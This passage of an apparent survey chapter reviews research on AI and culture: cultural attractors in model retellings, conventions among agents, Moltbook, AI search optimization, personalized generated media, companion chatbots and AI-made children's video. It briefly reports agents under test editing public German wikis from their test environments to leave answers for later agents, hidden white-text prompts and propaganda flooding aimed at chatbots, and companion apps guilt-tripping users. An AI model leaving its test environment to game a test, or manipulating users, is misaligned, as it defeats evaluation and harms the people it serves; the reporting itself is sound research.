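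They wanted to know whether the texts approached a cultural attractor, a form toward which retellings drift whatever version they started from. For each property of the texts, such as length, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

The attractor's position is I / (1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. If I is 600 characters and s is 0.25, the position is 800 characters and the strength is 0.75. A text of 2,000 characters would then end at 1,100, and one of 400 characters would end at 700, so both would move towards 800. With a strength of 1, every text would end at the same length.

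Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and rude texts quickly became polite. Length had weaker attractors that varied by model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. Attraction was strongest when models had the most freedom, such as when they continued a text instead of rephrasing it. Results after the first step often predicted later results poorly. When told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first wrote less toxic versions than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's versions were much less toxic than Mistral's.

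Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property, but under their definition any line with a slope between −1 and 1 produces one, so the attractors' strengths are more informative than their existence. The chains also left out people, who might reject a dull version or restore a lost joke. In a related experiment by Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023), ChatGPT's retellings tended to keep threatening, negative and gender-stereotyped details, as people's do. Keeping such details is compatible with low toxicity, because a text can describe a disaster in polite language.

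### Conventions among agents

Agents that exchange messages can settle on shared habits. Researchers often study this with the naming game, in which two agents each choose a name and score points if the names match. Each agent then meets other partners and remembers only its recent rounds. The agents have no explicit incentive to agree as a whole group (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, 2026), but Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that they still do (*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, 2024). Groups also favoured particular names even when agents tested alone showed no preference, and a small, stubborn minority could overturn an established name.

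Critics objected that the models may simply have recalled this game from their training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the experiment was meant to show how agreement develops in a standard game, not whether it would arise in any conditions. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open whether agents form conventions when nobody has set up a game for them.

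An accident in 2026 provided some evidence of how AI systems pass culture to one another. In May and June, OpenAI was testing agents on timed questions about public statistics, and many of them discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their test environments. They began leaving questions and answers there for one another. Each agent lost its memory when its test ended, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through these pages. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed the edits of 1,201 usernames.

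The agents copied what they could see, roughly in proportion to how common it was. If a fifth of the last 30 usernames contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. Only 6 percent of the name parts agents used were new. The agents also copied wording, such as whether to write R4 or #4 for the fourth round of a test. When one form was more common on the page and another was more common in other recent edits, agents used the page's form 72 percent of the time, so different pages developed different habits. A model in which newcomers copy recent names without preferring any of them matched the data well. The same model also describes fashions in human first names.

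The record shows what the agents could see, not what they read. The agents may also have been very similar models, and a more varied population might copy less. Agents that copy also don't necessarily learn what works. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tested agents in a game where players search for the location with the highest payoff. Language-model agents copied more than people did, but the correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was only 0.25, compared with nearly 0.9 for simpler search programs.

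### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and to be inventing a private language. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

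In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they converge on community norms. Of 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, 130 contained a group of posts that a language model judged to follow a clear common pattern. Agents also complained about violations. On one day in February, 96 percent of the site's posts were for a token-trading scheme. Of 886 posts that discussed the scheme in unrelated submolts, 305 were complaints. Agents, particularly popular ones, tended to post more after their most upvoted post than before it. But nearly two thirds of posts received no comments.

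In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tracked changes in what each agent wrote and came close to the opposite conclusion. Agents' later posts were no closer to the site's average than their earlier ones. Agents did not come to write more like their own most upvoted posts, and commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote next. Influential agents soon lost their position.

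Both can be right, because a submolt can have a common style that no agent learned there. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 submolts over 100 days. Newcomers' first posts resembled the submolt they joined (0.47 on a similarity scale) more than one chosen at random (0.34). Topic must explain some of this resemblance, since a first post in a cybersecurity forum will usually be about cybersecurity. Agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer, but the longest-standing members did not grow more alike. The pattern was far from universal, as twelve submolts became significantly more uniform and eight became more varied.

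Timing could also explain the finding about upvotes. Most agents joined during the launch rush, when posts had the largest audience, so an agent's most popular post may have come early.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) extended the record to October, with 4.2 million posts by about 185,000 agents. The number of agents active each week fell to less than a tenth of its peak of 124,000. Much as on human sites, a few posts received very many comments, and a ten-hour-old post attracted new ones at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But posts with twice as many comments had only about 1.7 times as many upvotes, compared with about twice as many on Reddit. These patterns were stable for months, but they do not show that agents learn from each other, because a feed that favours new and popular posts might produce similar patterns without any learning.

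### How much people steered the agents

The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted alone. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, but an owner can prompt one at any time, so irregular posting suggests human prompting. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give about 1.4.

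Li classed 15.3 percent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 percent as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is imperfect evidence of human influence, because an autonomous agent on a laptop that sleeps at night would look human-influenced, and an agent whose owner dictates posts on a regular schedule could look autonomous. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that even an agent that nobody prompts follows files in which its owner has described its beliefs and personality. The norms in *MoltNet* could therefore come partly from owners who ran dozens of similar agents. The lack of adaptation that Li, Li and Zhou observed could come from instructions that never changed.

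De Marzo, Marin and Garcia reply that people could hardly have steered so many interactions individually. This defends their statistics on attention well, but not the claim that agents invented a religion. The German wikis are better evidence that agents influence each other, because nobody had asked those agents to cooperate or told them what to call themselves.

### How an AI intermediary chooses pages

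Some people now write for AI readers. The economist Tyler Cowen said in 2025 that he had written his latest book mostly for AIs, which might learn from it in training. Most publishers have a more immediate aim. They want to be quoted by AI intermediaries, which are systems that search, summarize or choose works on a person's behalf.

Suppose a father asks an AI search system which Welsh folk festivals suit small children. The system turns his question into several search queries and collects candidate pages. Software then divides the pages into passages and ranks the passages by how well they match the question, often by comparing embeddings. A language model writes an answer from the best passages and links to some of the pages. The answer may not link to a festival's website because the search missed it, another site's passage ranked higher, or the model used its information without linking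 to it.

Publishers who adapt to an AI intermediary have to supply passages that are easy to find and reuse, rather than hold a viewer's attention as creators do for a recommender. They put a direct answer near the top of the page, phrase headings as likely questions and try to get other sites to mention them. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) named this practice generative engine optimization and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised a page's share of the AI-generated answer by up to about 40 percent, while repeating search terms had little effect.

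Much of that gain came at other pages' expense. When pages added references, the fifth-ranked search result's share more than doubled, while the top result's share fell by about 30 percent on average. If every publisher did the same, most of the advantage would presumably disappear. The systems tested are also old now.

A model can use a page without adopting its claims. Alexander Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models pages that disagreed about a controversial question. A page's relevance to the question had the most influence on which side a model took, while scientific references and a neutral tone had little effect.

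Some web pages contain text meant only for machines. In 2024 Roose tried to improve his reputation with chatbots by adding praise of himself to his website in white letters on a white background. He included a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the Moon. Some chatbots soon described him more warmly, and one mentioned the prize but treated it as a joke.

Propagandists may be doing this on a much larger scale. A pro-Russian network called Pravda publishes millions of articles a year on sites with few human visitors. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a rate of only 5 percent, mostly on narrow questions with little reliable coverage. The two teams asked about different claims, which probably explains part of the gap. If Alyukov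 and colleagues are right, flooding the web works best on obscure subjects, where a chatbot has little else to retrieve.

### Do models prefer AI text?

A publisher might also appeal to an AI reader by having an AI write the page. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. Models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did, especially for products. The human comparison matters because the AI-written descriptions could simply have been better, but there were only 13 human judges.

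Sunhao Dai and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in retrieval, where ranking software placed AI rewrites above human originals with the same meaning. Both experiments used older models and isolated texts, while commercial search also considers factors such as links and a site's reputation. If the bias persists in commercial search, writers who want to be found have a reason to run their prose through a chatbot, even if their human readers prefer the original.

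### Lost visits

A page that an AI system cites may still get few visitors. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result after 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of searches that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of the searches that showed one. The gap between 8 and 15 percent may overstate the effect of summaries, because Google shows them more often for questions, which a short answer may settle anyway.

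Google disputed the study, and in August of that year it said the total number of clicks it sent to websites was roughly stable. But a Reuters Institute report from January 2026, using data from the analytics company Chartbeat, found that Google searches were sending about a third fewer visits to news sites than a year earlier. Both could be true if other kinds of site, such as forums, gained what news sites lost. Some of the decline may have other causes, such as changes to Google's ranking.

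AI answers can also reduce how much people write in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen about 25 percent relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The remaining posts received about the same votes as before, so the decline was not limited to poor posts. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT in private leaves nothing online for other people to read or for later models to learn from.

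## Media generated for one person, and AI characters in social life

When ChatGPT answers a programmer's question, usually only that programmer reads the answer. Companies have begun to make videos tailored to individual viewers. They also run AI characters that keep people company, advertise clothes, release songs or argue on forums.

### From choosing to making

A recommender can only choose among existing items. If Tomás wants a short comedy about beekeeping and nobody has made one, a recommender will offer him the closest match, perhaps a lesson on hives. A generator could make the comedy, record that he stopped watching during the opening titles, and leave the titles out of the next episode.

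The fullest published account of such a system is *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, generates video advertisements to match its users' interests.

| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | A model turns a user's history into codes for the subject and style of a video she might like, in about 0.1 seconds | Deployed |
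| Script | A language model turns the codes and product details into shot-by-shot instructions | Deployed for ads |
| Produce | AI agents plan the pictures, sound and effects and make the video, in about three minutes | Deployed for ads |
| Observe | The platform records clicks, likes and purchases | Deployed |
| Adjust | Engineers use these records to train the models further | Deployed, in periodic updates |
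| Make a new video while the user waits | The whole loop runs on the spot | Proposed |

Because users won't wait three minutes for an advertisement, the system stores its videos and shows each user one whose codes match the prediction. If none match, it shows the closest video and queues the missing one to be generated. A "personalized" video can therefore reach everyone with similar predicted interests. This also helps the system learn, because a video with one viewer would produce only one response.

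In training, each candidate video earns a reward:

reward = user feedback − λ₁ × (shortfall in match) − λ₂ × (shortfall in quality)

User feedback combines real responses with predicted engagement. Penalties apply only when a video falls below a set standard for quality or for matching the user's interests. Once a video meets both standards, further improvements are rewarded only if they raise engagement.

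In Kuaishou's own test, the full system earned 1.87 percent more advertising revenue than a strong recommender that chose among existing videos. The new codes raised revenue by 0.90 percent without generation, so generation and the training that came with it added only about 1 percent. That gain is valuable to Kuaishou, but it does not show that viewers liked the generated videos more. In blind comparisons, raters preferred the generated videos 53 percent of the time and those from an older automated method 34 percent of the time. The generated videos were not compared with human work.

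*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) covers systems that generate personalized images and systems that write news headlines based on a reader's past clicks. Personalization is further ahead in conversation than in video, because a chatbot already writes each reply in response to the last message. Developers can also adjust a chatbot's personality. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a way to make a model more or less relationship-seeking by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. A check with 297 people confirmed that the relationship-seeking behaviour they encountered increased with the setting.

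If a recommender can gain by changing its users' tastes, a generator could do the same with material made to change them. The Kuaishou results contain no evidence of this.

### Sora and Vibes

On OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Vibes, the best-known AI video feeds, people typed prompts to make short videos, which others could watch and remix. The apps ranked these videos much as TikTok ranks ordinary ones, but did not generate videos for each viewer.

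OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025 and closed it on April 26, 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Its main attraction was letting people scan their faces and appear in realistic videos. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that downloads fell from 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. In-app purchases brought in about $2.1 million over the app's lifetime.

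Users also made videos of dead public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI restricted these only after families and an actors' union protested, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). OpenAI gave no reason when it announced Sora's closure, but Constantin attributes it to the computing power that Sora used (*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, 2026). The closure is weak evidence that people dislike AI video, since a product can be popular and still cost too much to run.

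Meta launched Vibes, an AI video feed, inside its Meta AI app in September 2025. By February 2026 it was testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico and claiming "strong early traction", according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Meta also said people were generating three times as much content in the Meta AI app as a year earlier. However, Vibes did not exist a year earlier. *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) notes that the company gave no exact usage figures.

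### What shared works do

Critics of personalized media worry that people who watch different things will have less to talk about. A 2014 experiment by Gus Cooney, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson supports this. Students in groups of four watched short films separately and then chatted. One student in each group had seen a better film than the other three, and felt worse than they did after the conversation because they felt left out of it. If a generator made each person a better film of their own, they might enjoy their conversations less even though they liked the films more.

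Shared works can also change what people believe their neighbours accept. Eric Arias (2019) tested this in a Mexican village with a radio soap opera about violence against women. People who heard it in public, at a meeting or over the village loudspeaker, became more likely to reject such violence. Hearing the same programme privately had no detectable effect. The study covered only one village, but the comparison is valuable because only the way people heard the programme changed.

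Researchers usually measure common culture by audience overlap, the share of people who use both of two outlets. If 40 percent of people watch one channel and 30 percent watch another, chance would give an overlap of 12 percent (0.4 × 0.3). James Webster and Thomas Ksiazek (2012) examined 236 American television channels and websites and found a great deal of overlap and no isolated groups of loyal users. But two people can use YouTube every day without seeing the same video, so audience overlap can stay high even if people see fewer of the same works.

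For single works, it is more revealing to calculate the chance that two random homes both watch a programme, which is p² if a share p of homes watch it. The table applies this to Nielsen's ratings of the top American series in three seasons.

| Season | Series | Homes with television that watched | Chance that two such homes both watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–53 | *I Love Lucy* | 67% | 45% |
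| 1986–87 | *The Cosby Show* | 35% | 12% |
| 2000–01 | *Survivor* | 17% | 3% |

The first row makes shared viewing look more common than it was, since fewer than half of American homes had a television in early 1953. But most of the decline clearly came before YouTube opened in 2005, and well before generative AI, as viewers gained more channels and spread out among them. People also talk mostly to friends and colleagues, who have more in common than people in two random homes do.

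Many people still seek out shared works, though they may also want some media made just for them, such as a bedtime story or a workout playlist. The 2025 Super Bowl drew 127.7 million American viewers, a record at the time, and people in the Music Lab experiment downloaded songs that others had already chosen. Meta told reporters that even on Vibes, users sent many of the AI videos directly to friends.

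### Companions, influencers and performers

Some AI characters are synthetic participants, meaning they take part in social life as a person would. They differ in how much of the character AI produces and who earns money from it.

A companion is a chatbot with a name and a personality that talks privately with each user and usually remembers past conversations. The company behind it often sells subscriptions, which gives it a reason to encourage attachment. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that when users said goodbye to six companion apps, more than a third of the replies used manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. The company can also change the character. In February 2023 Luka, which runs the companion app Replika, stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role play. Some users said they were grieving for a partner, and Luka restored the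 feature for existing users the next month.

A virtual influencer is a fictional person with a public social media account. Aitana López, a pink-haired fitness enthusiast, belongs to The Clueless, an agency in Barcelona. Its staff plan her life, generate pictures of her and edit them. The agency collects the advertising fees and said in 2023 that she earned up to €10,000 a month. AI mainly supplies her appearance, so she is more like a cartoon character run by a marketing team than an AI companion.

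Synthetic performers are AI-generated singers or actors. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes lyrics for the synthetic singer Xania Monet and uses the music generator Suno to produce the voice and the music. In 2025 Monet reached a Billboard radio chart and Jones signed a recording deal. The income goes to Jones and her business partners, while Suno earns subscription fees from its users. A listener who likes Monet's lyrics is responding mostly to Jones's writing.

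### Accounts that pass as people

Other AI accounts depend on people not knowing they are AI. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, many of which promoted suspicious cryptocurrency sites. They found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted refusals containing the phrase "as an AI language model". More careful operators would not leave such traces, so the count is weak evidence of how common these accounts are.

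The best-known field experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who persuades them. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. For some comments, they first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender and politics from previous posts. Some AI accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

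The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. This shows that AI accounts could join the forum's discussions and persuade people. The size of their advantage is uncertain because the human comparison included casual commenters, and because an invented history as a trauma counsellor may persuade people more than an argument does. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. After complaints about deceiving users without their consent, the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

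### Companions and loneliness

Studies of AI companions and loneliness seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure effects over different periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found a clear immediate benefit. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after either kind of conversation, did not change significantly after YouTube, and rose by about 5 points after doing nothing.

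In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness fell by an average of about 6 points per session. But over the week, loneliness declined at least as fast among 362 people who only answered the daily questions as it did among the chatbot users. The sessions brought relief, but there is little sign that it built up from one day to the next.

Longer experiments found no overall benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Loneliness fell only among those who texted a student, by around 9 percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did improve students' mood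 compared with the diary.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika to playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika, which is some evidence that companion chatbots are not inherently addictive.

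It is unclear why texting a student worked better. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did, so a lack of warmth can't explain the difference. Students were more likely to return a human partner's support than a chatbot's, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks that giving care may matter as much as receiving it. The psychologist Nicholas Epley suggests in Fortune (2026) that the reason is that talking to a chatbot does not make people feel known by another person.

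Heavy use looks worse, but it is harder to study because researchers rarely control how much people use a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned the topics and whether people typed or spoke. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the participants decided how long to chat, so growing loneliness could have caused the heavy use. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but everyone had used the chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot caused the drop.

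Two year-long studies examine whether loneliness precedes chatbot use or follows it. In one, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure was also more stable, so the evidence that people turn to chatbots because they are lonely is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

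*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a chatbot service with many user-made characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People whose use was more intense at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that the lack of in-person contact mainly explains the link with well-being, but their estimates support this only weakly. A rise of one standard deviation in intensity was associated with a fall in well-being of 0.02 standard deviations through reduced contact and 0.06 through other routes, although the second figure was not statistically significant. Because the researchers measured contact and chatbot use at the same time, they also can't rule out that people who were already seeing less of their friends turned to the chatbot.

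*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) avoids this problem by taking AI away. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them $40 a week to give up AI, some for two weeks and a control group for one day. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely and spent more time with other people. Only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. ChatGPT may therefore replace small encounters, such as asking a colleague for help with a spreadsheet, even for people who don't use it as a friend.

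This is the strongest evidence that regular AI use can increase loneliness, but participants knew they had given up AI and may have made a special effort to see people. The experiment also concerned a general assistant, and all participants had agreed to be paid to stop using AI, which the most attached users might refuse to do. A similar experiment with people who already use AI companions would be more informative about companions than trials that assign a chatbot to people who never wanted one.

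The effects on isolated people are particularly uncertain. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the texting trial, suggests that companions might help isolated elderly people, who have fewer chances to meet others than students do. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Unhappy people may be the most likely to seek such support, so this finding doesn't establish that companions caused the lower well-being.

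### Rules for AI characters

Most rules for AI characters start with disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and every three hours during a long one. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A California law in force since January 2026 requires disclosure if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required that chatbots tell users they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

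China's rules on human-like interactive services took effect on July 15, 2026, and address dependence as well as disclosure. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 told companies to look for signs of dependence, make it easy to leave a conversation, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Shortly before the rules took effect, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents.

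Most of the use that researchers have studied would be too short to trigger a reminder after two or three hours. In Fang and colleagues' trial, even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. Companion users also generally know they are talking to software, so reminding them of it may change little.

Separate rules cover synthetic performers. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in their advertisements, with a fine of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Under a 2023 contract with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Hollywood studios must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a synthetic performer in place of an actor. The union objected publicly in 2025 when a production company promoted Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", to talent agents.

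Disclosure rules would matter most for accounts that pass as people, but the operators of those accounts have the strongest reason to ignore them. A 2019 California law bans using undisclosed bots to sell something or influence a vote. The Zurich accounts did neither, so the law probably would not have covered them even if they had been run from California. Reddit's moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them.

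## Children's media made and chosen by AI

Many children start watching online video before they can talk. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,054 American parents in May 2025 for *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*. Among those with a child under two, 62 percent said the child watched YouTube, up from 45 percent in 2020. By age two, 40 percent of American children have their own tablet, according to Michigan Public's *Tablets for tots?* (2025).

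### Why young children are a special case

Long viewing is poor evidence that a video is good for a small child. In *Behind the Screen* (2026), a Brookings panel discussion, the paediatrician Jenny Radesky explains that small children look at whatever is flashy and new because they are still learning to control their attention. Researchers can check whether a feed serves adults by comparing what adults click on with what they say they want, but a two-year-old can't answer a survey, complain, or tell a careful programme from a careless one.

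Children also choose little of what they watch. A parent may pick the first video, but autoplay then starts whatever the recommender selects next. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay told the same panel that young children need a clear ending to stop watching, and autoplay removes it.

Small children like to watch the same thing many times, and each viewing can carry advertisements. Repetition can also benefit them. In 1999 Alisha Crawley and colleagues showed preschoolers one episode of the television programme *Blue's Clues* on five days in a row, and the children's understanding of it improved.

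Good programmes can have lasting effects. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2019) compared American counties with good and poor reception of *Sesame Street* when it began in 1969. Children in counties with good reception were later more likely to be in the right school year for their age.

### Elsagate

In 2017 journalists and parents found many disturbing videos on YouTube that posed as children's entertainment, a scandal that became known as Elsagate. In one, a dentist painfully pulled out the teeth of an imitation Peppa Pig. In others, adults dressed as Spider-Man and Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, acted out wordless scenes with injections and pregnancies. The makers put phrases such as "learn colors" in the titles so the videos would appear in searches, and some reached YouTube Kids, the company's app for children up to 12. People did most of the work of making the videos,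 and one operation in Vietnam had a team of about 100.

That November YouTube said it had closed more than 270 accounts, removed over 150,000 videos and taken advertisements off nearly two million. A larger change came from YouTube's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over breaches of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). From January 2020, YouTube stopped personalizing advertisements and recommendations on child-directed videos (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *COPPAcalypse?*). A recommender can still base its suggestions on the video that is playing.

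AI has since revived the genre. In 2025 YouTube terminated two channels that showed AI-generated violence against animals and stopped payments to three others after *WIRED* asked about them, according to Tubefilter (2025). But much AI video for children is carelessly made rather than shocking, and rules against shocking content don't cover errors such as a song that teaches the wrong letters.

### From script to payment

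One person can now automate nearly all the work of such a team. A language model writes the script, image and video generators draw the scenes, other programs supply the voice and music, and an automatic publishing tool uploads the result. 张 (2026) adds in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* that some accounts try different covers, characters and scenes and keep those that get the most views. These accounts don't need to know what suits children, because the recommender's response determines what they keep.

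The channel Jo Jo Funland posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, about 50 a day, according to Mother Jones' *This is your kid's brain on AI slop* (2026). *Sesame Street* has posted about 3,900 in 20 years, and its producers set learning goals before anyone writes a script. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, told the Brookings panel that his team did the same, and changed unfinished programmes if children who tried them were confused or bored.

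At that volume, a channel can earn money even if each video gets few views. Suppose it posts 1,500 videos a month, each gets 2,500 views, and the channel earns $1 per 1,000 views. It would make $3,750 a month. A studio that releases three videos a month would need 1.25 million views on each to earn the same. If the channel's videos were Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical clips, it would earn much less, about $188 a month at 5 cents per 1,000 views.

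YouTube pays uploaders 55 percent of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos. Videos marked "Made for Kids" earn less because they cannot carry personalized advertisements, which gives uploaders a reason to leave the label off. Companies that sell AI tools also collect fees, and so may people who teach others to make the videos. Some tutorials have promised $7,300 a month, according to Passionfruit's *Cocomelon Ripoffs Are Targeting Kids*, but this sales pitch is not evidence of income. Kapwing estimates that 278 AI channels together earn over $100 million a year, but that figure is not limited to children's channels.

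Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, told *The New York Times* that making AI videos for children had become her full-time job. She said that children's television also relies heavily on visual effects. Google, which owns YouTube, has invested $1 million in Animaj, a studio that makes AI videos for children, according to DIGIT.

### How much of it children see

The most quoted figure comes from a single session in which over 40 percent of the videos YouTube recommended after a CoComelon song contained AI-generated pictures. The session was part of the *New York Times* investigation that interviewed Hassan, reprinted in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). Over several weeks, reporters played videos from popular children's channels and then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time, reviewing more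 than 1,000 videos in all. According to Digital Trends, they used a private browser, so the feed did not reflect any real child's viewing. The investigation shows that YouTube recommends such videos to young children, but one session is not enough to establish how often.

An earlier study, *Slop for Kids* (Mintz and Bozzi, 2025), suggests that most AI-generated children's videos reach few people. The researchers searched YouTube for videos from 2022 to 2024 that mentioned both AI and children, and found 194 AI-generated children's videos in English and 34 in Portuguese. The median video had about 2,500 views, even though they had discarded the least watched, but one Portuguese nursery rhyme had 39 million views. Their search would have missed videos whose makers did not mention AI, and the tools have improved much since then.

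In *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026) studied 361 two-year-olds in the American Midwest. They collected links to the last ten videos watched by the regular YouTube viewers among them, and rated 1,032 videos. About 39 percent relied heavily on attention-grabbing effects, such as unnecessary sounds and animations, and only 17 percent had high educational quality. Children from richer families tended to watch better videos. Children with weaker self-control did not watch worse ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

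Most of these videos predate today's AI tools. The families took part between 2022 and 2024, and three quarters of the videos were uploaded before about April 2023, when AI video generators were still crude. What YouTube offered toddlers was therefore already poor before those generators improved. Repeating the study with current viewing histories would show how much AI has changed it.

### What is wrong with the videos

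Three specialists in child education examined 605 AI-labelled videos from TikTok, RedNote and YouTube for *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The most common faults included distorted bodies, dangerous behaviour that a child might copy, missing safety warnings and confused logic. Racial or cultural discrimination was much rarer. The researchers selected videos with tags about both AI and children, so their data can't be used to estimate how common such videos are.

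Mother Jones describes a song about car rides in which children sit in the front without seat belts and learn that "green means right". It also describes a video of a baby eating honey, which can cause fatal botulism in infants, and a song about the 50 American states in which the on-screen text spells one "Conmecticut". A parent who checks only the first few seconds can miss such errors.

Franz worries that children who see balls teleport or frisbees hang in the air may learn the wrong rules about the world. This is possible, but Woods and colleagues note that toddlers are poor at applying what they see on a screen to real life, which should limit wrong lessons as well as right ones. A child can also find out how balls move by rolling one. Errors about traffic and food are more worrying because she can't safely test them. Even videos without such errors leave a child worse off if they replace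 better videos, play or sleep.

### Toys and story generators

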